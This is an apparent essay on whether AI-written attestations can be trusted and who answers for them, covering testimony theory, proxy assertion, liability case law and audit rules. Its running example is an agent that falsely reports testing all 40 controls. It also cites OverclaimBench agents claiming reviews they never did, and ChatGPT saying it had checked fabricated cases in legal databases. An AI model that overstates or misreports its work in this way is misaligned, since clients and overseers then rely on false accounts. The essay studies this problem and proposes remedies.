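Philosophers disagree about why a speaker's word is a reason to believe something. Richard Moran defended one answer, the assurance view, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argued that when speakers tell someone something, they explicitly assume responsibility for its truth, and that this makes the utterance a reason to believe it. This reason is different in kind from ordinary evidence such as a footprint. Goldberg quotes Moran as calling what the speaker provides a "guarantee".

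*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) defines telling more exactly. A speaker sincerely tells a listener something if she asserts it intending him to gain a reason to believe it by recognising that intention, and he does recognise it. For example, a woman tells a man who seems to need the time that it is noon. He gains a reason to believe her just by understanding what she is doing, without first collecting evidence about her reliability. Other facts, such as her watch running fast, can still defeat that reason.

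Hinchman points out that if the man ignores her without any such grounds, he slights her. An eavesdropper who doubts her doesn't slight her, because she didn't invite him to trust her. Her invitation also lets the man hold her responsible for giving a reason if somebody challenges him about the time. If she has none, he can complain that she misled him, but the eavesdropper can't.

On the evidential view, all that matters is how likely a statement is to be true, given that this speaker made it. The speaker's taking responsibility for it counts only as a sign of reliability. Graham (2020) makes this kind of reply in a review of Moran's later book, suggesting that an assurance may itself be evidence. For example, a friend who says that a store closes early tonight would hardly vouch for it without some idea of the closing time.

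Two cases seem to favor the evidential view. A habitual liar can give assurances as earnestly as anyone, yet nobody has good reason to believe him. And when a woman tells a man the time, an eavesdropper seems to learn it just as well as the man does. A defender of the assurance view can reply that the liar's record cancels the reason his assurance would otherwise give, and that the eavesdropper learns the time from evidence, while the man also gains a right to complain.

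If a human auditor signs the statement about 40 controls, then on the assurance view her signature itself gives the client a reason to believe it. If an agent writes the statement and nobody signs it, the client can rely only on the agent's reliability, and in OverclaimBench at most 47% of claims of full review were true. On the evidential view, a signature makes the statement more likely to be true only if it leads someone to check the work, so it doesn't help if a manager signs without opening the transcript.

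A signer's responsibility can give a client a much better reason to act on a report, even if it doesn't make the report more likely to be true. Suppose two reports are each 95% likely to be true, and relying on a false one would cost the client $1 million. The expected loss from relying on either is $50,000. If the signer of one report would have to pay $800,000 of the damage, the client's expected loss on that report falls to $10,000.

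The client also has less reason to check the signed report. A recount that always caught the error in time would be worth up to $50,000 for the unsigned report and only $10,000 for the signed one. This weaker incentive is efficient if the signer has already done the recount, but dangerous if the signer assumed that the client would do it.

### Testimony, instruments and technology

*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) argues that what people learn from a chatbot is neither testimony nor an instrument's reading. Philosophers who study testimony usually assume that a testifier intends to tell someone something, can be held responsible for its truth, and is a suitable object of trust. Machines seem to meet none of these conditions. Elizabeth Fricker, for instance, classes automated railway station announcements as fake testimony.

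Freiman thinks accounts of instruments don't fit well either. They deal with things like a fuel gauge, where the fuel in the tank determines the needle's position. They focus on whether the gauge and the driver's eyes are reliable, and don't help much with the content of a sentence. Freiman therefore proposes a category of "technology-based beliefs", which come from a non-human source but have content expressed in natural language. He rejects the idea that a chatbot passes on the joint testimony of everyone who wrote its training text, because those people didn't intend to tell the user anything.

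*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that a language model inherits the products of testimony but not the standing of a testifier. It also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than who said something, where it came from and what counted against it. A model trained on thousands of clean audit opinions may therefore imitate one very well, but the auditors who signed those opinions haven't vouched for what the model writes.

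According to Jülich, Saxena's *Assertion without a speaker* (2026) favors instruments. Jülich quotes its remark that nothing attaches "the address of a ground" to a model's output. A driver who doubts a fuel gauge can follow the wire back to the tank, but a language model's sentence has no similar link to its grounds, even when it is true.

An engineer can have ordinary software count the distinct controls in the test log and insert the total into the report. The tests then determine the number, so the client can treat it as an instrument reading. If the model predicts the number instead, the same sentence has no fixed connection to the log. For an attestation, the useful distinction is therefore how each sentence was produced. A report can contain both kinds of sentence, so its layout should show which is which.

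Bell's master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), argues that inventing new categories for AI does little to settle the important questions. This seems fair in the client's case. If the client learns that a belief is technology-based, they know that no person told them anything, but they still have to decide whether to believe it and whom to blame if it is false. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, addresses what is missing more directly, arguing that people who publicly assert something should stake some reputation on it.

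### Judging an AI as a source

People can judge unfamiliar sources without a theory of testimony. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, considers five ways of doing so and finds that they work poorly when applied to chatbots.

One way to decide whether others may rely on an AI's statement is to ask whether the AI is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of what people write and no separate model of the world. His example is the two lawyers fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. Today's agents can often check the source, but they don't always do so. In OverclaimBench, for example, agents claimed to have done full reviews when they hadn't.

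Readers also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the subject along with the vocabulary. A language model can learn the vocabulary without the subject, so a well-written audit report from a model is poor evidence that an audit took place.

Judging whether a statement is plausible helps readers catch only obvious mistakes. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a term from a handful of philosophy papers, and ChatGPT said it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the name that this is wrong. The statement about "all 40 controls" has no such visible error, because 40 is the number the client expects.

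A reader can also check a source on topics the reader already knows and then trust it on others, which Magnus calls calibration. This works with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. But a chatbot's success on one topic is a poor guide to how it will do on the next. ChatGPT answered a question about a well-known related topic fairly well and then got the thesis badly wrong.

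The last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Asking the same chatbot twice, or asking two similar ones, adds little because the answers may contain the same errors. Magnus asks why a reader who also consults traditional sources should consult the chatbot at all.

His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022, and he doesn't claim to prove that chatbots can never be trusted. The access-control client is also better off than his reader because the agent leaves a transcript. Calibration works again if the client picks the controls at random instead of checking the familiar ones. If nine of the 40 were never tested, a random selection of ten controls will include at least one of the nine about 95% of the time:

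chance of missing all nine = (31/40) × (30/39) × … × (22/31) ≈ 5%

The client then looks for ten tests in the transcript instead of 40. The calculation depends on the transcript being genuine and on the agent not knowing which ten the client would choose.

### Whether people check

Few of these methods help if readers don't use them. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI-generated search answers about the 2024 European elections. They varied the answers' topic, accuracy, cited sources and warnings to verify. Participants then chose which answers they would verify. According to Jülich's summary, cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer.

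The experiment measured people's intentions to check, and they may check even less when checking takes time. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a small effect. But a vendor that links to the transcript under its report shouldn't assume that readers will open it.

Citations may reassure people who never open them. In a large US experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found that links and citations increased trust in AI search results, even when the citations were wrong or invented. Showing readers the evidence itself seems to work better. In an experiment with 560 people, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants who had web search results available rated false AI-written content as less accurate than those without them did.

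Explanations have a similar weakness. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025. Readers in their study got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. This is compatible with Knor and colleagues' result if sources help the readers who use them but don't lead many more readers to use them.

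Lumbroso wants an agent's record to state what would have reversed each important decision. For control 37, the entry might be that the control passed because the system rejected an expired password, and would have failed if the login had succeeded. An agent can invent such a condition too, but even an invented one gives a third party something specific to test. He also describes a convention that requires every completion report to name what the agent did not verify. A reader who sees "not verified: controls 32 to 40" doesn't need to open the transcript to find the gap.

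### Who can sue over a false statement

Someone who loses money by relying on a careless statement may have a claim for negligent misrepresentation. A client usually also has a contract with the auditor or vendor that made the statement. An outsider who relied on it, such as a bank, has no such contract, and courts have long worried about how many outsiders a careless professional should have to compensate.

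The leading American case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified a balance sheet for a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., showing a net worth of more than $1 million. The company was insolvent, and about $700,000 of the customer debts on its books was fictitious. The accountants had supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but without knowing which lenders. Ultramares relied on one of these copies when it lent Stern money, and it lost the money.

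Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because, he wrote, allowing it might expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let a fraud claim go to trial. The accountants had certified, as a fact within their own knowledge, that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books. If they had no such knowledge, believing the statement would not excuse them. A firm takes a similar risk if it certifies an AI agent's statement about 40 controls as fact when nobody at the firm has looked at the tests.

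Many US courts now follow a more generous rule, section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Someone who supplies false information in the course of business is liable if all of the following are true:

- The supplier failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information.
- The person who lost money was justified in relying on it.
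- That person belongs to a limited group whom the supplier meant to guide, or knew the client meant to guide.
- The loss came from the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind, or one substantially similar.

Under this rule, the vendor doesn't need to know the bank's name. If the client ordered the report to support a loan application and told the vendor so, the bank can probably sue. If the client posts the report on its website and a stranger buys shares because of it, the stranger probably can't.

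English law also looks at the purpose of the statement. In *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics firm, and then taken it over. It complained that Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when the firm had really lost more than £400,000. Caparo was among the intended readers of the accounts, but the House of Lords held that the auditors owed it no duty, even if they had been careless. The law requires audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise the managers, not to help individual shareholders decide whether to buy more shares, which is how Caparo had used the accounts.

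The law's distinction between intended and unintended readers resembles Hinchman's between the person told and the eavesdropper, although the reasons differ. Cardozo was concerned with the size of the liability. That concern applies differently to AI, because an agent can write thousands of reports, each for a known client with a known purpose. If they all contain the same error, each client falls within the limited group for its own report, so section 552 does little to limit the vendor's total liability.

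The defendant in such a case is whoever supplied the information, as Air Canada was in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where a customer had relied on the airline's chatbot. A vendor that never compared its agent's reports with the transcripts would find it hard to show reasonable care. It might answer that its standard warning, "AI can make mistakes", made it unreasonable to rely on the report. An English bank won on similar grounds in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), because it had given its careless credit reference "without responsibility". On the assurance view, a speaker who disclaims responsibility takes away the reason to believe her that her word would have given. An attestation sold with a warning not to rely on it is therefore worth very little to the buyer. UK legislation now limits such disclaimers.

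### What a stated opinion implies

The vendor could also soften the statement to "we believe the company's access controls are effective". The US Supreme Court considered this kind of wording in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). When Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, sold shares, it stated that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued as well.

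The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a speaker who says "we believe" does assert one fact, that they hold the belief. An opinion can also mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor may take it to imply something about how the speaker formed it. The Court's example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect more inquiry than that behind a statement in a formal filing, though they might not expect it behind an offhand remark.

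Under the decision, a company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion, and investors who sue must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge that made the opinion misleading. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test. The ruling interprets section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers documents filed when a company sells securities. It wouldn't govern a private report on access controls, though the same questions arise there.

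If an agent writes "we believe" and nobody at the vendor has read the report, probably no one holds the belief. The sentence might then be false even if every control works.

It is harder to say what inquiry a client can assume was done. When an opinion appears under an auditor's name with no mention of AI, the client will assume that a competent person examined the test results. If nobody did, the opinion is probably misleading. When the opinion discloses that an AI wrote it, the client can still expect the AI to have run the tests, but may not know whether a person looked at the results afterwards. The term "AI review" also has no settled meaning. It could refer to reading every line of a file or to running a search that displayed one line of it.

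A vendor can avoid the problem by describing the inquiry in the letter. The letter would list the controls the agent tested, describe the method, and name the person who compared the result with the transcript, or state that nobody did. If the transcript in the vendor's files contains 31 tests and the opinion implies 40, the opinion conflicts with information the vendor holds, even if no employee has read the transcript. It is uncertain whether a court would treat an unread transcript as part of what the vendor knew, but a vendor would be unwise to rely on not having read it.

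### Proofs in place of a speaker

Readers can check some claims without relying on anyone's word. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, in a project with its partner Theorem, its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Such proofs used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

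To prove that a program has some property, someone first writes the property as a mathematical statement. The proof is a series of steps from the program's code to that statement. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from fixed rules, so a reader who runs it doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. A model that often lies about its work can still write a valid proof, and the checker rejects any invalid one.

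One of the results concerns single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, built from a library for RISC-V processors. The proof shows that these programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error occurs when a program uses memory it shouldn't, which intruders can often exploit. In outline, the theorem has this form:

for every input x of size at most N, running the program on x causes no memory error

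The proof covers every possible input, which testing can't do because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes, too many for anyone to try.

The proof covers only the statement. The program might crash on an input larger than N, and a multithreaded version might crash too. Another program might use the same library in a way the test programs don't. A program can give a wrong answer or reveal a password without any memory error. The proof also assumes that the checker works and that the mathematical description of the processor matches the real chip.

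The reader also has to check that the proof is about the right software. Claude fixed bugs in some of the libraries before proving anything, so a client still running the old code can't rely on a proof about the new version. Jülich notes a similar problem with his certificates, since a genuine committee report may pass every check and still concern the wrong lease.

For the access-control client, a useful theorem might be that the system opens a file for a user only if that user is on the access list. This would be much stronger than testing control 37 with one wrong password, because it would hold for every user and every file. But if the list still includes an employee who left last year, the intruder can get in through her account even though the system satisfies the theorem.

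No proof checker could have caught this, because the theorem takes the list as given. Somebody chose "the list names the user" as the property to prove, and somebody else was supposed to keep the list up to date. Jülich leaves it to the institutions that set the $500,000 threshold in his corruption example to defend it. Someone must likewise defend the choice of security property, because the client may want to know why it doesn't require current employment, and the proof doesn't show why.

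A theorem about the software also can't establish a past event, such as someone running 40 tests last March. Jülich mentions a system that builds proofs from records that software tools have vouched for, and outputs a conclusion only when it has a proof. Its conclusions still depend on the tools having recorded what happened. A vendor that advertises its product as "proved secure" turns a statement about access lists into a promise about intruders. The client can check the statement by running a program, but needs a signer for the promise.

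## Whether a person or company speaks through the AI

A vendor that sends the access-control report to a client may count as having made the statement, much as a company speaks through its spokesperson. The report would then be a proxy assertion, and the vendor would be its principal, the party that makes the assertion. The vendor has assets and can be located, so if the line about 40 controls is its own assertion, it matters much less that the agent has no savings and may stop running once it delivers the report.

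### The proxy view

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) divides the author's role between a machine and the party responsible for it. In one example, a computer generates driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk. Perhaps no human had ever considered that route, so the software is the source of the content. But Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion or a promise, since it can't vouch for its own reliability.

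He compares the machine to a child on an errand. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour, without knowing the price or the brands. Lisa has to speak to the shopkeeper and make some choices, but anyone who wants to know why they bought whole wheat flour has to ask Bart.

Nickel allows that this responsibility may lie "with nobody at all" unless law or convention assigns it to someone. He also foresaw that companies might exploit the uncertainty. For example, if an airline's automated ticket seller missed a price rise, the airline might argue that the sales weren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions.

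In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) give conditions under which a machine speaks for someone else, the principal. The principal must have authorised the machine, and what the machine says must fall within the principal's commitments. For example, a state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earned $50,000, even before anyone writes to the taxpayer. An official who sends the demand puts that commitment into words.

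Green and Michel imagine RobotCop, a police robot that measures drivers' speeds, asks why they were speeding, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They argue that it could make assertions on the police department's behalf without being conscious. They claim only that such a machine is technologically possible. A simpler system that sends automatic speeding letters would convey information, but they doubt that it would assert anything, because it has no beliefs or objectives.

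In an audit, unlike a tax demand, no earlier commitment by the vendor determines how many controls the agent tested, so the vendor has to commit itself to the agent's findings in some other way.

### What authorisation requires

Suppose a manager at a vendor tells an AI agent to "audit the 40 controls and write a report." If the agent saves the report in the manager's folder, it is only a draft. But if the manager has set up the software to email every finished report to the client under the vendor's name, the vendor has arranged in advance to present the agent's words as its own.

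Williams and Bayne call this attitude "blanket endorsement". They object that the proxy view works only where someone has adopted that attitude, and that most conversations with general-purpose chatbots have no clear principal. They make the same objection to the philosopher Arora's version of the view, which also counts talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions. These objections are a problem for a general theory of chatbots, but less of a problem for attestations, which need a named signer anyway.

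Garcia-Godinez's *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) describes authorisation as a transfer of power, so principals can pass on only powers they have. Someone who doesn't own a house can't authorise an estate agent to sell it. Similarly, a vendor with no licence to issue audit opinions doesn't gain one by having software write them. A proxy may also authorise further proxies if the terms of its authorisation allow it, as when a trade union lets its steward hire a consulting firm to run surveys. A vendor whose agent delegates work to subagents should therefore decide whether the subagents' findings also go out in the vendor's name.

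A principal that gives only a general instruction may not be the author of every word. Garcia-Godinez considers a company that authorises a spokesperson to announce a new policy but doesn't specify the wording. If the spokesperson uses inaccurate or insulting language, the company has announced the policy, but those words may not be its own. He adds that the company can still be responsible for them. A vendor might similarly admit that it issued an audit report but deny that it stated "all 40".

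That defence is too broad. It implies that an honest company can never make a false statement through its spokespeople, because every honest company wants them to be accurate and any inaccurate statement would fall outside their authority. Green and Michel seem to reject that conclusion, since they hold that a tax official who manipulates the figures in a letter has lied on the state's behalf. The limits of a proxy's authority must therefore depend on the kind of statement, not on whether it is true.

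The law also protects listeners who can't see a company's private instructions. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company must honour what someone said in its name if the company's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the speaker could speak for it. The doctrine developed for human agents, but its reasoning applies equally to an AI-written report on the vendor's letterhead.

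Garcia-Godinez's account may rule out AI systems as proxies, because it requires both principal and proxy to be agents who act intentionally and accept their roles. A dog, for example, can't be its owner's proxy, although the owner may have to pay for the damage it does. If an AI agent is more like the dog, the vendor is responsible for the report without being its author. The client might recover the same amount either way, but would have no assurance that anyone at the vendor believed the line about 40 controls or had grounds for it.

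The vendor can avoid this problem by adopting the report. If an authorized employee reads the finished report and signs it for the vendor, it becomes the vendor's statement, just as a certificate drafted by a lawyer becomes the statement of the officer who signs it. A general instruction may be enough to make the vendor liable, but adoption also gives the client someone who has considered this particular report.

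### Löhr's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event but nobody is a suitable candidate. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea in 2004, imagined a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned.

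Löhr argues that chatbots create a distinct "speech act responsibility gap". He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that takes about a year to learn its owner's habits. In his example, Amazon warns buyers that the device will make mistakes until then.

Löhr accepts the proxy view for purchases. If the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the owner an apology and the chocolate. But Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible if Alexa wrongly tells the owner that the sun is shining, or promises to buy a new product when it comes out and then doesn't. Amazon sold a device that was still learning, and its technicians would find no fault and couldn't explain why this particular error happened. If the errors continued after the learning period, Amazon would be liable for selling a defective product, but not for what Alexa told the owner.

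Löhr also argues that a speaker owes something to the particular person she addresses. If a woman tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, she owes that friend a true statement and a good reason for making it, whereas a negligent driver is answerable to the whole community as well as to the victim. Alexa's owner seems to have a personal complaint of the kind the friend would have if the woman failed in this. Löhr holds that the complaint can't be against Amazon, which didn't control or foresee the statement, and Alexa doesn't seem capable of owing anyone anything.

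Löhr prefers to broaden the concept of responsibility so that it applies to some chatbots. The only alternative he sees is to conclude that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave no language for describing what they do.

### The gap and a signed report

In Löhr's examples, nobody at the company sees the statement before the listener does. A signer can read what the model wrote before signing, so they don't have to predict it. They can correct "40" to "31", order the nine missing tests or refuse to sign. By addressing the signed report to the client, the signer also takes on a duty to that client in particular. Löhr's objection therefore doesn't apply to a report that someone has read and adopted.

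This point has more force when the agent keeps answering questions afterwards. Suppose the client asks the vendor's support chatbot about control 37, and it replies that the test included expired passwords. Nobody has signed that reply. Similarly, if a service sends out thousands of reports a month without anyone reading them first, nobody has adopted those reports.

Even then, a lack of foresight is a weaker excuse than Löhr suggests. A bakery that knows some of its loaves contain glass isn't excused by not knowing which ones. Similarly, a vendor may know from tests like OverclaimBench that many reports will be false, even if it can't predict which ones.

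Löhr could reply that this makes the vendor responsible for running a careless business, not for telling the client something false. The vendor can close most of this gap by promising in the contract to defend or withdraw any statement its agent makes to the client. The vendor would then owe the client an answer even if nobody there had read the statement.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. Like van Woudenberg and colleagues, they hold that asserting requires taking responsibility, which machines can't do. Requiring someone to accept responsibility is too strict for belief in general, since a reliable machine's output can be evidence even if nobody vouches for it. But the requirement seems right for attestations.

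### Make-believe and proto-assertion

There are two alternatives to the proxy view of chatbots. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, but that users treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. His main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he took her request as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death without believing that anyone has died.

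People can still learn about the world from make-believe. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can find the town of Crotone by looking at the arch of the boot. Mallory thinks pocket calculators work similarly. People treat the marks on the screen as answers and can rely on them because they match the results of correct arithmetic.

If Mallory is right, the auditor who seems to speak in the agent's report is a fictional character, whom the client can't hold accountable. But when the vendor sends the client the report as a factual account of the controls, the vendor is no longer engaging in make-believe. It is making the claim itself and can't defend itself by calling the report fiction. Mallory also accepts that people who sincerely believe they are dealing with a person are mistaken, rather than engaging in make-believe. The same is true of a client who doesn't know that an AI wrote the report.

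Williams and Bayne reject this view because it makes a chatbot no more of a speaker than a calculator. They also think the proxy view faces a dilemma. If the chatbot is like someone reading from a script, the view ignores how much the chatbot contributes. If it is like a spokesperson who chooses the words, it makes assertions about what the principal believes, which again raises doubts about whether it can assert anything. They prefer to treat chatbots, like toddlers, as proto-asserters.

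Even if a chatbot can partly assert what a report says, the report still needs a signer who fully asserts it, because responsibility for an attestation can't be partial.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An airline eventually disowned its software, much as Nickel had imagined. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total and applied within a week, but Air Canada wouldn't refund the difference.

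Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

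Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the false answer and lost money as a result. The airline pointed out that the correct information was on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

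Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers treated the chatbot's answer as information that the airline had published, so he didn't need a theory of machine speech. He asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, so it didn't matter whether the airline had foreseen that particular answer. This test is easier to apply to a learning system than Löhr's requirement of control over each statement.

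By the same reasoning, a vendor couldn't excuse a false report just because the client could have found the truth in the attached transcript. A court might still expect a security specialist to check more than a bereaved traveller would. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, giving no information about how the chatbot worked and failing to produce the contract terms it relied on.

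In 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and hadn't believed the claim. The ruling is compatible with the Air Canada decision, since defamation has its own rules and Air Canada was giving its own customer information about its own fares. A vendor reporting to its client on an audit it has sold is much closer to Air Canada's position.

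### Contracts made by software

US law has long allowed software to bind the party that uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody has read its terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party the contract would bind.

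The airline in Nickel's example therefore couldn't refuse to honor its ticket sales just because no employee had approved the prices. It might still argue that the price was so obviously wrong that the buyer must have noticed.

The word "agent" is misleading here, because the model law's official comments treat the program as a tool, not a representative with authority of its own, and make its user responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition for such programs.

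These laws determine whether a contract exists, not whether a statement is true. If the vendor's agent agrees by email to test 40 controls for $5,000, the vendor probably owes the client 40 tests. If the vendor runs only 31, the client can sue for breach of contract without showing who asserted that all 40 were tested. The bank would still need a claim for misrepresentation.

### Who could carry the statement

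At least three parties could take responsibility for the statement about 40 controls: the developer that trained the model, the company that deployed it, and an employee who reviewed the report. They differ in what they can control, what they know, and how much they can pay.

| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Can retrain the model, which affects every report, but doesn't run this audit | May know how often the model makes false claims, but usually knows nothing about these controls | Often large, though its contracts may limit what it owes |
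| Deploying company | Chooses the model, tools and instructions, and decides what reaches the client | Can keep the transcript and compare it with the report | Its own assets and any insurance |
| Individual reviewer | Can correct or stop this report, if the employer allows it | Good, if the reviewer has time to read the transcript | Usually only personal savings |

The deploying company is usually the best candidate for the speaker. In the example, this is the vendor. It sold the client the audit, it can have software count the tests and insert the number, and it can hold back any report that doesn't match its log. But a client that runs the agent on its own systems is the deploying company, and if it shows the report to a bank, the client is making the statement to the bank.

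The developer is better able to deal with faults that appear across many companies' reports. If it advertised the model as suitable for unsupervised audits when its own tests showed that the model often made false claims, it would be fair for the vendor to recover some of the cost from the developer. But the developer would struggle to defend the test of control 37, since it may never have seen the log.

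A reviewer can know more about a particular report than either company does, and the reviewer's signature is useful mainly because it shows that someone has looked at the evidence. The company should sign as well, because a reviewer can rarely pay for the damage if the report is wrong.

### Reviewers who absorb the blame

A company may also appoint a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

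In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg. Löhr mentions that many philosophers saw the crash as a responsibility gap, because it wasn't obvious that either Uber or the human driver could have anticipated and avoided it. People can disagree about how much control the driver had, but it was the driver who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

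Sparrow and Flenady see a similar danger that people may have to answer for statements they never asserted. If the vendor's software prints an employee's name under every report by default, the employee hasn't adopted any of them. A quick click on "approve" isn't much stronger evidence that the employee has adopted a report.

Suppose a reviewer has to approve 60 reports in an eight-hour day. That leaves eight minutes for each report, or 12 seconds for each of the 40 controls. The reviewer could check a random sample of ten controls for 48 seconds each, which may be enough to find a test in the log but hardly enough to judge whether it was a good one. If the vendor also penalises delays, reviewers have a reason to approve reports they haven't checked. Blaming one of them for the line about 40 controls wouldn't fix the cause of the error.

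To have real control, a reviewer needs the transcript, enough time to use it, and the authority to stop a report without asking the sales department. The vendor can measure how well the review works by slipping reports with known gaps into the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops.

The result greatly affects what a signature is worth. If an agent's audits went as the reviews in OverclaimBench did, at most 32 of every 68 reports that claimed all 40 tests would be true. The table gives the share of true reports among those that pass review, assuming the reviewer never rejects a true one.

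| Share of false reports the reviewer stops | False reports that pass, out of 36 | Share of passed reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 47% |
| A quarter | 27 | 54% |
| Half | 18 | 64% |
| Nine in ten | 3.6 | 90% |

A client can ask for this figure before relying on the signature. The figure can also protect the reviewer. If the vendor's own tests showed that reviewers working at that pace caught only a quarter of the false reports, the vendor would struggle to blame a reviewer for missing one.

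## Signing audits and filings that an AI prepared

Auditors, finance chiefs and lawyers already sign documents that AI systems helped to write. According to *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026), 90% of internal audit departments, which check their own organisation's controls, now use AI. The accounting firm EY (2026) expects AI agents to support every stage of its audits by 2028. Before signing a document, these professionals have to decide whether the work behind it is good enough.

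### The rules on AI in audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, has no standard specific to AI. The accountants' society CalCPA noted in August 2026 that older standards still largely govern AI tools. Under those standards, the audit team remains responsible for tasks it gives to a tool, as the audit software company Fieldguide points out. Board member Christina Ho called for clear guidance on validating AI models and documenting their use, in remarks covered by Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

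QC 1000, a new PCAOB standard on how firms control the quality of their audits, takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). The version the board adopted in 2024 requires a firm's leaders to certify a yearly evaluation of their own quality controls. The board has also reorganised its enforcement division into five new units, one named "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

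In March 2026, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on generative AI and AI agents in audits. It was the first such guidance from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The guidance adds no binding rules, and firms remain as accountable for audit quality as before, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*.

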